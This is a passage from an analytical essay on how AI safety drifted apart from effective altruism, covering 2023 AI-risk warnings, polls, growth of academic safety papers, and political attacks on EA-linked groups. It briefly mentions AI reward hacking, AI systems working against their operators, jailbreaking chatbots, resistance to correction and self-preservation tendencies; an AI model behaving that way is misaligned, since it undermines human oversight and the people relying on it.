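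We can check stated reasons by comparing what people say in public and in private. Someone who has outgrown EA or come to disagree with it should say much the same to a journalist as to an old friend from the movement, whereas someone who only fears what outsiders will think should keep their distance in public but speak warmly of EA in private. MacAskill's old colleagues fit the second description, as do people who call themselves EA-adjacent only in polite company. In the 2023 working group's anonymous survey, none of the eight wanted to stop using the term, but seven agreed that EA should avoid big media campaigns. Among people who stayed close to the movement, fear of outsiders' opinions probably explains more of the silence than lost belief does. By 2025, those outsiders could hold FTX, Altman's firing or EA's warnings about AI against it.

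## How AI risk became a public and an academic concern

The share of a field that uses a name can fall through dilution, when people join who never used it, or through abandonment, when existing members stop using it. Two of the five explanations, public concern after ChatGPT and academic interest in safety, work mainly through dilution because they depend on newcomers with no tie to EA. They can explain much of the separation only if there were many newcomers, they had little to do with EA, and they arrived at the right time.

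### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). Some researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, criticized the letter for giving speculative risks too much attention. According to the same paper, each side stereotyped the other, and the stereotype of people who feared extinction was that they were motivated by EA and longtermism. People who followed the argument could therefore hear about AI risk and its links to EA at the same time.

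The best-known warnings that year came from two scientists famous for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the danger full-time. According to Alexander, he put the chance that his invention would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio also became an activist and said he regretted his life's work. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, was not worried.

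On 30 May CAIS released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, in The New York Times, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hinton and Bengio, who were the two most cited computer scientists, the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. No leader of Meta had signed. The press release calls the signatories a "historic coalition" and does not mention EA.

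Some signatories had EA ties. Dario Amodei, for example, had been among the first 50 people to take the Giving What We Can pledge. But the statement gave people worried about AI risk authorities outside EA to cite. In 2021, a student trying to convince a sceptical professor might have had to cite Bostrom or an EA career guide. By the summer of 2023, the student could cite Hinton, even if the professor had never heard of EA.

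In November 2023 the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Governments were now using the term "AI safety" without referring to effective altruism, which had funded much of the early work. On 2 November, the second day of the summit, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried. An organisation that took EA off its website that month could have been reacting to the summit or the conviction.

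EA, and even Bankman-Fried, played some part in the rise of public concern about AI risk. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* gives FTX's Future Fund part of the credit for bringing ideas about AI risk into the mainstream in 2022, because its grants expanded the organisations and media projects that spread them. If that is right, without FTX there would have been no FTX scandal, but perhaps also somewhat less public debate about AI.

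### What Americans think about AI

Public unease about AI was growing before most people knew about chatbots, though it had little to do with extinction. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* compares surveys from 2020, 2024 and 2026 that asked Americans to choose between two statements, one about AI's potential to improve their lives and one about risks such as lost jobs, lost privacy and misused data. The share choosing the risks has risen since 2020.

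Most Americans endorse precautions against extinction from AI, but far fewer believe a superintelligence would kill everyone. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute on CAIS's statement calling for such precautions, and 70% agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same wording the following year. In June 2026, YouGov tested a stronger claim from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports that 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

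The trend has also been uneven. Elsey and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, compared their survey from early 2025 with earlier ones. An adult surveyed in 2025 had about a 59% chance of being more worried about AI than one surveyed in April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. Worry had hardly risen since the previous summer, and 56% of adults still worried only a little or not at all. Gallup and Bentley University then found that attitudes worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. Nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year before, as Semafor reported in *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by October 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about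 right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

These polls show how little EA has to do with public concern. In the 2025 Pulse survey, 44% of adults worried about AI at least "a fair amount", while only 1–2% could show that they knew what EA was. Even if everyone who knew of EA was worried, they would make up at most

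2 ÷ 44 = 4.5%

of worried adults. More than nineteen in twenty Americans who are worried about AI therefore have no EA label to drop, and they would probably not recognise it if somebody offered it to them.

The public also does not seem to divide its concerns as activists do. Elsey and Moss found that people who agreed that AI poses a significant danger also tended to agree with statements about bias and privacy, and they suspected that both answers reflect a general tendency to worry about AI. A newcomer with this general worry can support AI safety without taking sides in the dispute between EA and its critics.

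The polls establish that the pool of possible recruits was large and had almost no contact with EA, which is a condition for dilution. But they measure opinions, and the separation concerns people who work in the field and organisations that represent it. The polls don't show how many of the people who thought AI was moving too fast were recruited.

### The case for a separate movement

Some people in EA concluded that AI safety had outgrown the movement. On 18 September 2023, Barnes posted three diagrams of how the two fields overlapped. In the first, covering the years up to about 2022, AI safety lay largely inside EA. In the second, AI safety had grown. The third showed what he wanted to happen next, with EA and AI safety each expanding into new territory "rather than into eachother". He hoped EA would have the same relationship with AI safety that it already had with animal welfare and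 global health. He called all of this rough speculation.

In the comment proposing a separate movement, MacAskill gave reasons beyond the field's size and prominence, mostly about the effect on EA. He had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, such as high estimates of the risk from AI, and feared that he would think differently if he had been around different people. Local groups made this worse, because new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. If AI safety had its own institutions, EA could again be a question about how to do the most good, with several possible answers. MacAskill also wanted EA to survive in case AI progress slowed, the problem stopped being neglected, or the argument for AI safety turned out to be wrong.

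Plant's comparison with global health explains why AI safety could split from EA without a quarrel. People who care about global development can already work on it without taking part in EA, and he expected the same to become true of AI safety.

David Manheim's remarks in the same discussion suggest that the time was already near. He guessed that the British government's AI taskforce and related groups had hired about a hundred people. If he was right, and the whole workforce had numbered in the "high hundreds" six months earlier, one government had hired the equivalent of more than a tenth of it in half a year. He also observed that many AI safety people in EA didn't accept some of its main ideas, such as willingness to switch to whichever cause does the most good. He said they wanted to prevent an imminent catastrophe, and he was glad that they did.

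At an EA conference in London in 2023, David Nash met a newcomer who had completed an AI safety fellowship but had not realised the conference would discuss AI safety until someone suggested going. Nash thought AI safety had probably missed chances to grow because it lacked its own identity.

People who worked on global health had the opposite complaint. One worried that they were beginning to feel EA conferences were no longer for them, and another had asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth attending. The organisers expected about 10% of participants to focus on global health and development. Geoffrey Miller was among the few who wanted AI safety and EA to overlap more. He argued that people who work on animal welfare could ask how advanced AI would affect non-human vertebrates, which AI safety had largely ignored.

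None of these arguments relies on FTX, the TIME article or EA's reputation. If the scandals had been the motive, someone would probably have said that AI safety needed protection from EA, but MacAskill's main concern was protecting EA from AI safety. His silence about FTX is not strong evidence by itself, because he had been close to Bankman-Fried and had reasons not to mention him. But his argument would be just as strong if FTX had been honest, because it rests on the size of the field, the attention it was getting and its effect on EA.

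MacAskill and Barnes recommended a separation, but that does not show that anyone acted on it. Nor has AI safety's funding become like that of global health. Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reports that EA dominates the non-profit world of AI safety. Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024.

### Safety research before ChatGPT

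Academic research on AI safety has an accepted starting point in 2016, six years before FTX fell. That year a group of researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which, in the account of Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, turned the fears of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. It set out five problems:

- A system may cause damage as a side effect of pursuing its goal.
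- It may exploit a loophole in the way its designers score its performance ("reward hacking").
- People may be unable to check its work closely enough to correct it.
- It may do something dangerous while trying out new actions.
- It may fail when conditions differ from those it met in training.

A computer scientist can work on any of these without holding a view about extinction. But the agenda was connected to EA's circles. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, described OpenAI's small safety team on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2017.

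AI safety gained a foothold at conferences, which matter more than journals in machine learning. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), by February 2021 workshops and panels on AI safety were a regular fixture at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three of the field's main conferences, although safety still had no independent conference. Many academics kept their distance. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. That stigma gave people in computer science departments a reason to avoid EA's vocabulary long before the FTX scandal.

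The best count of papers is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classified it as safety, reliability, ethics or general work on AI's capabilities.

| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted | Multiple of the previous year's count |
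|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 3 | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 7 | 2.9 |
| 2021 | 31 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 48 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 101 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 370 | 42 | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 744 | 61 | 2.0 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 83 | – |

Growth clearly came before November 2022. Authors had submitted the papers counted for 2022 by that summer, so neither the scandal nor ChatGPT can have prompted them, and there were already more than five times as many as in 2019. But most of the growth came afterwards. If the count had multiplied by the same factor in the next three years, it would have reached

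48 × (48 ÷ 9) = 256

in 2025, when the real figure was 744. Starting from 2020 instead, because nine papers are a shaky base, gives a projection of only about 120. So the earlier trend accounts for somewhere between a sixth and a third of the safety papers of 2025.

Much of the rise in academic interest seems to have the same origin as the rise in public concern, which makes it less likely that academic interest was a separate cause. The number of safety papers nearly quadrupled in 2024, the first year in which nearly all of them were written after ChatGPT's release. The growth should have been gradual if academic machine learning had taken up safety purely for its own reasons. Public concern may have encouraged researchers, or they may simply have had powerful language models to study for the first time.

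Some counts define AI safety more broadly. One by CSET in February 2022 found eight clusters of safety research with a little over 15,000 papers, less than 1% of AI research, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), later counted about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* puts growth over those years at 315%, or about 33% a year, but it includes subjects such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported an especially large increase in 2023, though safety was still only about 2% of AI research. On ETO's definition, safety has grown at about the same rate as AI research as a whole, while the narrower subjects that EA cares about have grown much faster than the rest of machine learning.

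### Who wrote the papers, and who paid for them

The same LessWrong analysis offers the most direct test of dilution. It searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 retrievable papers from 2026. The number of linked papers grew 30-fold, but their share fell from 56% to 16% because the number without a link rose from four to 804. Researchers outside the tracked organisations therefore account for about 85% of the increase.

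Money from EA donors appears on few of the papers. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest philanthropic funder, is credited on 120 of about 2,300, or roughly 5%. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, is credited on ten. These figures are lower bounds, because authors don't always name their funders, and the search covered only the first part of the acknowledgments. They also leave out the groups and courses through which students find the subject. A doctoral student who discovered AI safety through an EA reading group and then joined an ordinary university laboratory would count as an outsider. (A grant from BlueDot, which grew out of an EA group, paid for the analysis itself.)

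The list also includes organisations that few would call EA, such as Google DeepMind and Mila, the Montreal institute, so the share with a link to EA must be lower still. Conference papers are also where one would expect EA to matter least. The analysis excludes workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. It includes only nine papers on "control", the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their operators, compared with 657 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

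Most researchers who publish on AI safety don't seem to specialize in it. Roytburg and Miller searched papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 9,634 authors who had published there on safety but not ethics, of whom only 1,233 had more than one paper in the collection. Somebody who writes a single paper on how to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules has no particular reason to adopt or reject a movement's name. More than four in five collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, which suggests that safety grew much more by drawing in machine learning researchers than by winning over its critics in AI ethics.

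Some scholars argue that AI safety never belonged to EA alone. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. They saw increasing growth in this research since 2016. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes the question of whether an AI would let people correct it, a long-standing EA concern. They place this work in the same tradition as the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They think that tying AI safety to existential risk excludes people who do the same work for other reasons.

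The apparent size of this wider tradition depends on where one searches. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched databases of academic papers and, as they acknowledge, left out the online forums. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examined those forums and found a community built on EA's ideas. Both descriptions can be accurate. Engineers who had spent years making image classifiers more reliable had never belonged to EA, so they could not separate from it. When people began to call that work "AI safety" too, the share of the field with any tie to EA fell, even though nobody had changed jobs or opinions.

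### What machine learning researchers believe

Surveys show that concern spread among researchers well beyond EA. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey of people who had published at top conferences. According to Alexander, 72% of them wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016 and 69% in the summer of 2022. Nearly all of the rise therefore came before ChatGPT and the scandals, and researchers had approved of safety work for some time before many of them began to do it.

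AI researchers' approval does not mean that they share EA's priorities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked them to name in their own words the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction, because they think such questions hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the survey's methods.

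The two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10%, want more safety research, and still worry most about fraud, because fraud is certain and happening now. Both surveys also relied on volunteers. Only about 5% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed the questionnaire, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer.

In a smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 people, two-thirds of them academics. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Introductory courses that grew out of EA teach this idea as basic material, so most respondents had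 evidently come to accept the concern without taking such a course. One in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and some came from a safety fellowship, so the sample probably overstates how well researchers in general know the field's ideas.

### Dilution and abandonment

The evidence for dilution is strong. By 2026 most people writing safety papers had no visible link to the field's older institutions, and almost no members of the public who worried about AI knew what EA was. Dilution explains why the average newcomer lacks the EA label, but it cannot by itself explain why people who had the label gave it up.

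The difference matters for how one reads any fall in the name's use. Suppose that *N* organisations existed in October 2022 and *E* of them used the EA name. A fraction *d* of those drop it, and *M* new organisations appear, none of which adopts it. Then

share using the name = *E*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*N* + *M*)

In the invented example, *N* is 100 and *E* is 60. The share falls to 30% if 100 organisations appear and nobody drops the name, or if none appear and half of the original users drop it. It also falls to 30% if 50 organisations appear and a quarter of the original users drop the name, because 45 ÷ 150 is 30%. In that mixed case, there is no single right way to divide the fall between newcomers and departures. If we count the newcomers first, they lower the share from 60% to 40%, so dilution accounts for 20 of the 30 points. If we count the departures first, they lower the share to 45%, so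 dilution accounts for only 15.

The surveys of EA's own members measure abandonment of the name separately from the arrival of newcomers, since every respondent was already in the movement. In December 2022, 38% said that FTX had made them less willing to associate with EA in public. ChatGPT was then only weeks old, the pause letter was three months away, and the newcomers had not yet arrived. In the follow-up survey a year later, 31% had stopped referring to "EA". By then the public had been discussing AI for months, but the surge in academic papers was only beginning, so academic newcomers arrived too late to have caused much of this change.

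Dilution could still lead organisations to abandon the EA name later. A research institute might have started with ten staff, nine of them from EA, and now employ a hundred, 20 of them from EA. Its director might take EA off the website because it no longer describes most of the people who work there, not because of FTX. Such departures should be gradual, follow changes in staff, and leave little bitterness. That fits the old colleagues who told MacAskill that they still loved EA but were busy with AI, but it fits badly with the people who backed away from the name within weeks of the bankruptcy or who now disparage it.

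ChatGPT and the scandals could also have combined to make groups abandon the EA name, even without dilution. In 2021 an AI safety group could describe itself as part of EA and expect few outsiders to read the description. After the spring of 2023, journalists were asking who was behind the warnings, and a group might have deleted the name even if its staff hadn't changed.

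## What the name cost in policy work and company politics

In the autumn of 2023, reporters, investors and politicians in the United States began using "effective altruism" as an accusation against people working on AI, including many who had never used the name. If FTX made that accusation damaging, then the political pressure was partly a result of the scandals. But policy groups also had their own reasons to avoid the name.

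### Reasons that need no scandal

A group that wants Congress to pass a law usually needs support from both parties. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology experts to work in government and at think tanks, had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025). A senator's aide can welcome a "technology fellow" without having to explain effective altruism.

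Critics of EA on the left and the right sometimes object to the same policy. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, accused EA think tanks of using their access to the Biden White House to push for hawkish policy on China. The conservative Washington Examiner drew attention to Horizon fellows who had worked on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China.

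Organised donors attract suspicion whatever they believe. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive who had built his own network of advisers in Washington. Schmidt's network drew that criticism even though it didn't use the EA name.

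Experts also want to be heard as experts. When RAND (2022), one of the country's oldest think tanks, announced in June that Jason Matheny would be its next chief executive, it called him an economist, a technologist, a national security expert and a longtime civil servant. In August, RAND's profile *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022) listed his priorities as strengthening democracies, preventing technological disaster and countering "Truth Decay" in politics. Yet in 2017 Matheny had told an EA audience that government jobs offered "low-hanging fruit" for effective altruists. FTX was still in business when RAND published these descriptions, so the scandal cannot explain them. This is weak evidence, though, because an old think tank has little reason to advertise its new chief's ties to a movement.

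Another RAND employee, the military sociologist Marek Posard, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that EA was not "particularly helpful" for AI policy. He thought the same of effective accelerationism, a rival movement that wants AI to advance quickly and had no scandal like FTX. He objected to both because they reflected a small group's assumptions about the world.

### Fellows, think tanks and a billionaire's money

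The first big story was Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023. It reported that Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Some worked for the senators leading the chamber's work on AI. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million to RAND that year and $97 million to CSET since 2019.

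Politico's sources made three main complaints:

- Fellows were helping to write laws in which their funder had an interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy.
- Licences for advanced AI, which some people in the network supported, would protect the leading companies from competitors.

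Those named disputed all three. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. He also said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon turned down donors who wanted specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it was "misguided" to think the organisation was acting for profit, and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. RAND said its guidelines stopped funders from influencing its analysis, and CSET said it chose its own research and recommendations.

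Politico's story mentions FTX once, describing EA as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". None of the story's allegations depend on that phrase. But a reader who had never heard of EA would have learned about the movement and its most famous supporter's disgrace in the same sentence.

The fellowship was already keeping its distance from any one movement before FTX collapsed. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", but did not expect them to have "any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023, after the collapse, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer mentioned catastrophic risks. FTX may explain that change, but so may ChatGPT or Horizon becoming a separate organisation with other donors.

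In December Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report on their most advanced models. Politico's newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) describes employees who feared that RAND had become a means of putting EA's ideas into policy. RAND later said that its researchers had given technical advice when policymakers asked for it, and that Matheny had played no part in writing the order.

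A longer feature followed on 30 December, reposted as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. In it, an unnamed biosecurity researcher called EA's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration", and Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, called the movement a "cult". Bankman-Fried came up because Connell thought effective altruists liked to go by three initials, as "SBF" did. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, had heard that officials found the movement's members arrogant and out of touch because they demanded huge changes when Washington was used to modest, concrete requests. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that experts from universities and civil society now recognised the risks too, and that critics should weigh the arguments instead of dismissing them.

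In the feature, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology said he now preferred "systems safety" to "AI safety", which he called "a tainted word". He blamed EA's takeover of the subject and the tech money behind it, not Bankman-Fried. If other engineers felt the same way, a group that replaced "effective altruism" with "AI safety" would still have been associated with EA.

Politico's reporting was still influencing politicians the following year. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding details of RAND's role in the executive order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz saw the order as a way for the government to control speech and protect established AI companies. His letter cites Politico repeatedly. It mentions effective altruism once, to describe a former OpenAI director, and doesn't mention FTX. It also calls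 Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, fifteen days after Bankman-Fried's conviction, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had close ties to EA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on CEA's British board, according to The Daily Beast. Shortly before the firing, OpenAI had told VentureBeat that none of its directors were effective altruists. Gizmodo discussed that denial alongside the wider effort to move away from EA after FTX. *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* (2023) defended the movement against much of the blame but also called the denial false.

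Investors and executives blamed EA within days. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the benefits of AI. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want AI to slow down.) Roberts (2023) compared the episode with FTX in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, writing that for the second November running, a celebrated company with links to EA and a founder called Sam had fallen into chaos.

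The people involved describe a quarrel about trust. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner told a podcast Altman had lied to other directors to push her out after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board had lost trust in Altman and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. OpenAI commissioned the review and released only the summary, so the findings deserve some caution. But Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) quotes a joint statement in which Toner and McCauley also complained about conduct, citing "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight".

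EA therefore took the blame for a decision it may have had little to do with. The episode would probably have damaged the name even without the fraud at FTX, because Khosla and Armstrong objected to directors who put fear of AI ahead of the company.

FTX may still have made things worse inside OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that EA had been an issue in the company's politics in the months before the firing, particularly after Bankman-Fried's conviction, and that executives had discussed the company's associations with the movement as a problem shortly beforehand. This is some of the best evidence that the scandal affected an AI company's attitude to the name, since it concerns what executives told one another in private. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* (2023) said that EA's reputation had "cratered" the year before.

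### California's SB 1047

The next big fight was over a California bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required companies that train the largest and most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored it.

Opponents brought up EA's ties in articles against the bill. One in Reason magazine described AI safety as a movement backed by billionaires "like Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz" and driven by a doomsday prediction. Another in the online magazine Pirate Wires pointed out that CAIS had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and complained that CAIS and similar groups had neutral, official-sounding names. Nathan Calvin, CAIS's senior policy counsel, said CAIS had set up the lobbying arm because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help.

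CAIS did not mention EA on its own pages, but critics still applied the label based on its grant records, and they treated the neutral name as a disguise. In Politico's first story, a former congressman had similarly said that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy and EA. Both cases fit Reardon's view that evasion can look worse than the connection.

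Most opposition to the bill was about its contents. Hundreds of academics, including the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, thought it unworkable, and several Democrats in Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. His veto message does not mention EA. Opponents could use the EA label to discredit the bill's sponsors, but there is no sign that it decided the outcome.

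### Anthropic and the Trump administration

After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, Anthropic was the main company under attack. It supported regulation and had hired people from the Biden administration. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025) mentioned Anthropic's clashes with the White House, but its main target was Matheny. An unnamed former Defense Department official accused him of placing people who shared his "doomerism" throughout government, and the story cited his 2017 speech to an EA audience as evidence. RAND replied that he valued a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. Matheny could not have avoided this attack by dropping the label in 2023, because the speech was already public.

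David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear to win rules that suited it, and blamed the company for a rush of state laws. His post did not mention EA or FTX. Dario Amodei responded in a public statement, where he listed the points on which Anthropic agreed with the administration and said that AI should be a matter of policy, not politics.

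On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism while trying to force the armed forces to accept its terms. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei had said the day before that it could not in good conscience give way. Hegseth invoked effective altruism even though Anthropic's president had called it an outdated term a year earlier.

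By then, opponents could use the label against almost anyone who wanted to restrain AI. A Washington Examiner headline from May 2026 traces Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters, to effective altruists. Some critics preferred the word "doomer". According to the blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* (2026), the New York Post promoted a report from the Bull Moose Project that put a network around Coefficient Giving at the centre of "doomer" spending. The report's headline figure of $611 million combined donations to candidates with money for AI safety organisations, so it doesn't show how much politicians received. The blog post called the coverage deceptive.

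### What the critics objected to

One way to test how much these attacks relied on FTX is to count how many mention it. The table covers eight texts from 2023 to 2025 that criticise EA's ties to AI or report such criticism. It records whether each text names FTX or Bankman-Fried, and whether it includes objections to donors or the staff they place, to EA's ideas, or to particular rules and controls.

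| Text | FTX named | Donors or staff | EA's ideas | Rules and controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roberts, November 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Politico, December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VentureBeat, January 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Federalist, April 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cruz's letter, September 2024 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
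| Fox News, September 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Examiner, autumn 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **4 of 8** | **7 of 8** | **6 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

Only Roberts builds an argument on FTX. Politico's two stories mention Bankman-Fried to identify the movement or to joke about it. The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, did much the same when it attacked the appointment of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to a federal agency, calling EA "the movement popularized by Sam Bankman-Fried". It complained that "ideologues" were infiltrating the government to restrict AI. If we add the Reason article and Hegseth's post, five of ten attacks name FTX. All five date from 2023 or 2024, so critics seem to have stopped mentioning the fraud while continuing their attacks.

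The eight texts are not a random sample, and they are not independent of one another. Two come from Politico, Cruz's letter relies on Politico's reporting, and the Washington Examiner repeats a quotation about conflicts of interest from Politico's first story. The count also leaves out anything people said only in private. A critic who never mentions FTX may still have first heard of EA because of it. Later texts could even have stopped mentioning FTX because the damage was complete and nobody needed to explain why "effective altruist" was an insult.

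### Would the name have cost anything without FTX?

People who blame the scandals can argue that groups doing policy work had a reason to avoid the name only because Bankman-Fried had ruined it. Matheny's speech partly supports them. In 2017 he could openly urge effective altruists to take government jobs while he was a senior official, but eight years later his words were material for an exposé. OpenAI's internal discussions also fit this view, as do West's reports that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX.

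However, much more than EA's reputation had changed since 2017. Before ChatGPT, few people in Washington cared what effective altruists thought about AI. By the autumn of 2023, Congress was considering licences for AI companies, and people with EA funding were advising on the licences. Companies that stood to lose from regulation now had a reason to look for weaknesses in its supporters. If FTX had been honest, those supporters might have been a bigger target, because Bankman-Fried would still have been giving away money and influencing politics.

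The other side argues that any ideological label hurts in politics. The best evidence for this predates the bankruptcy. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published 25 days before FTX filed, reported that criticism of the movement was growing along with its wealth and ambitions. CSET, which received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch, already had a neutral name by then, and new groups kept choosing such names after the collapse. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023) describes the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which had EA-linked funding, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose founder said he was funding it himself.

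But CSET, like CHAI, never called itself EA. A group that already used the name had to weigh the harm of keeping it against the harm of appearing to hide it.

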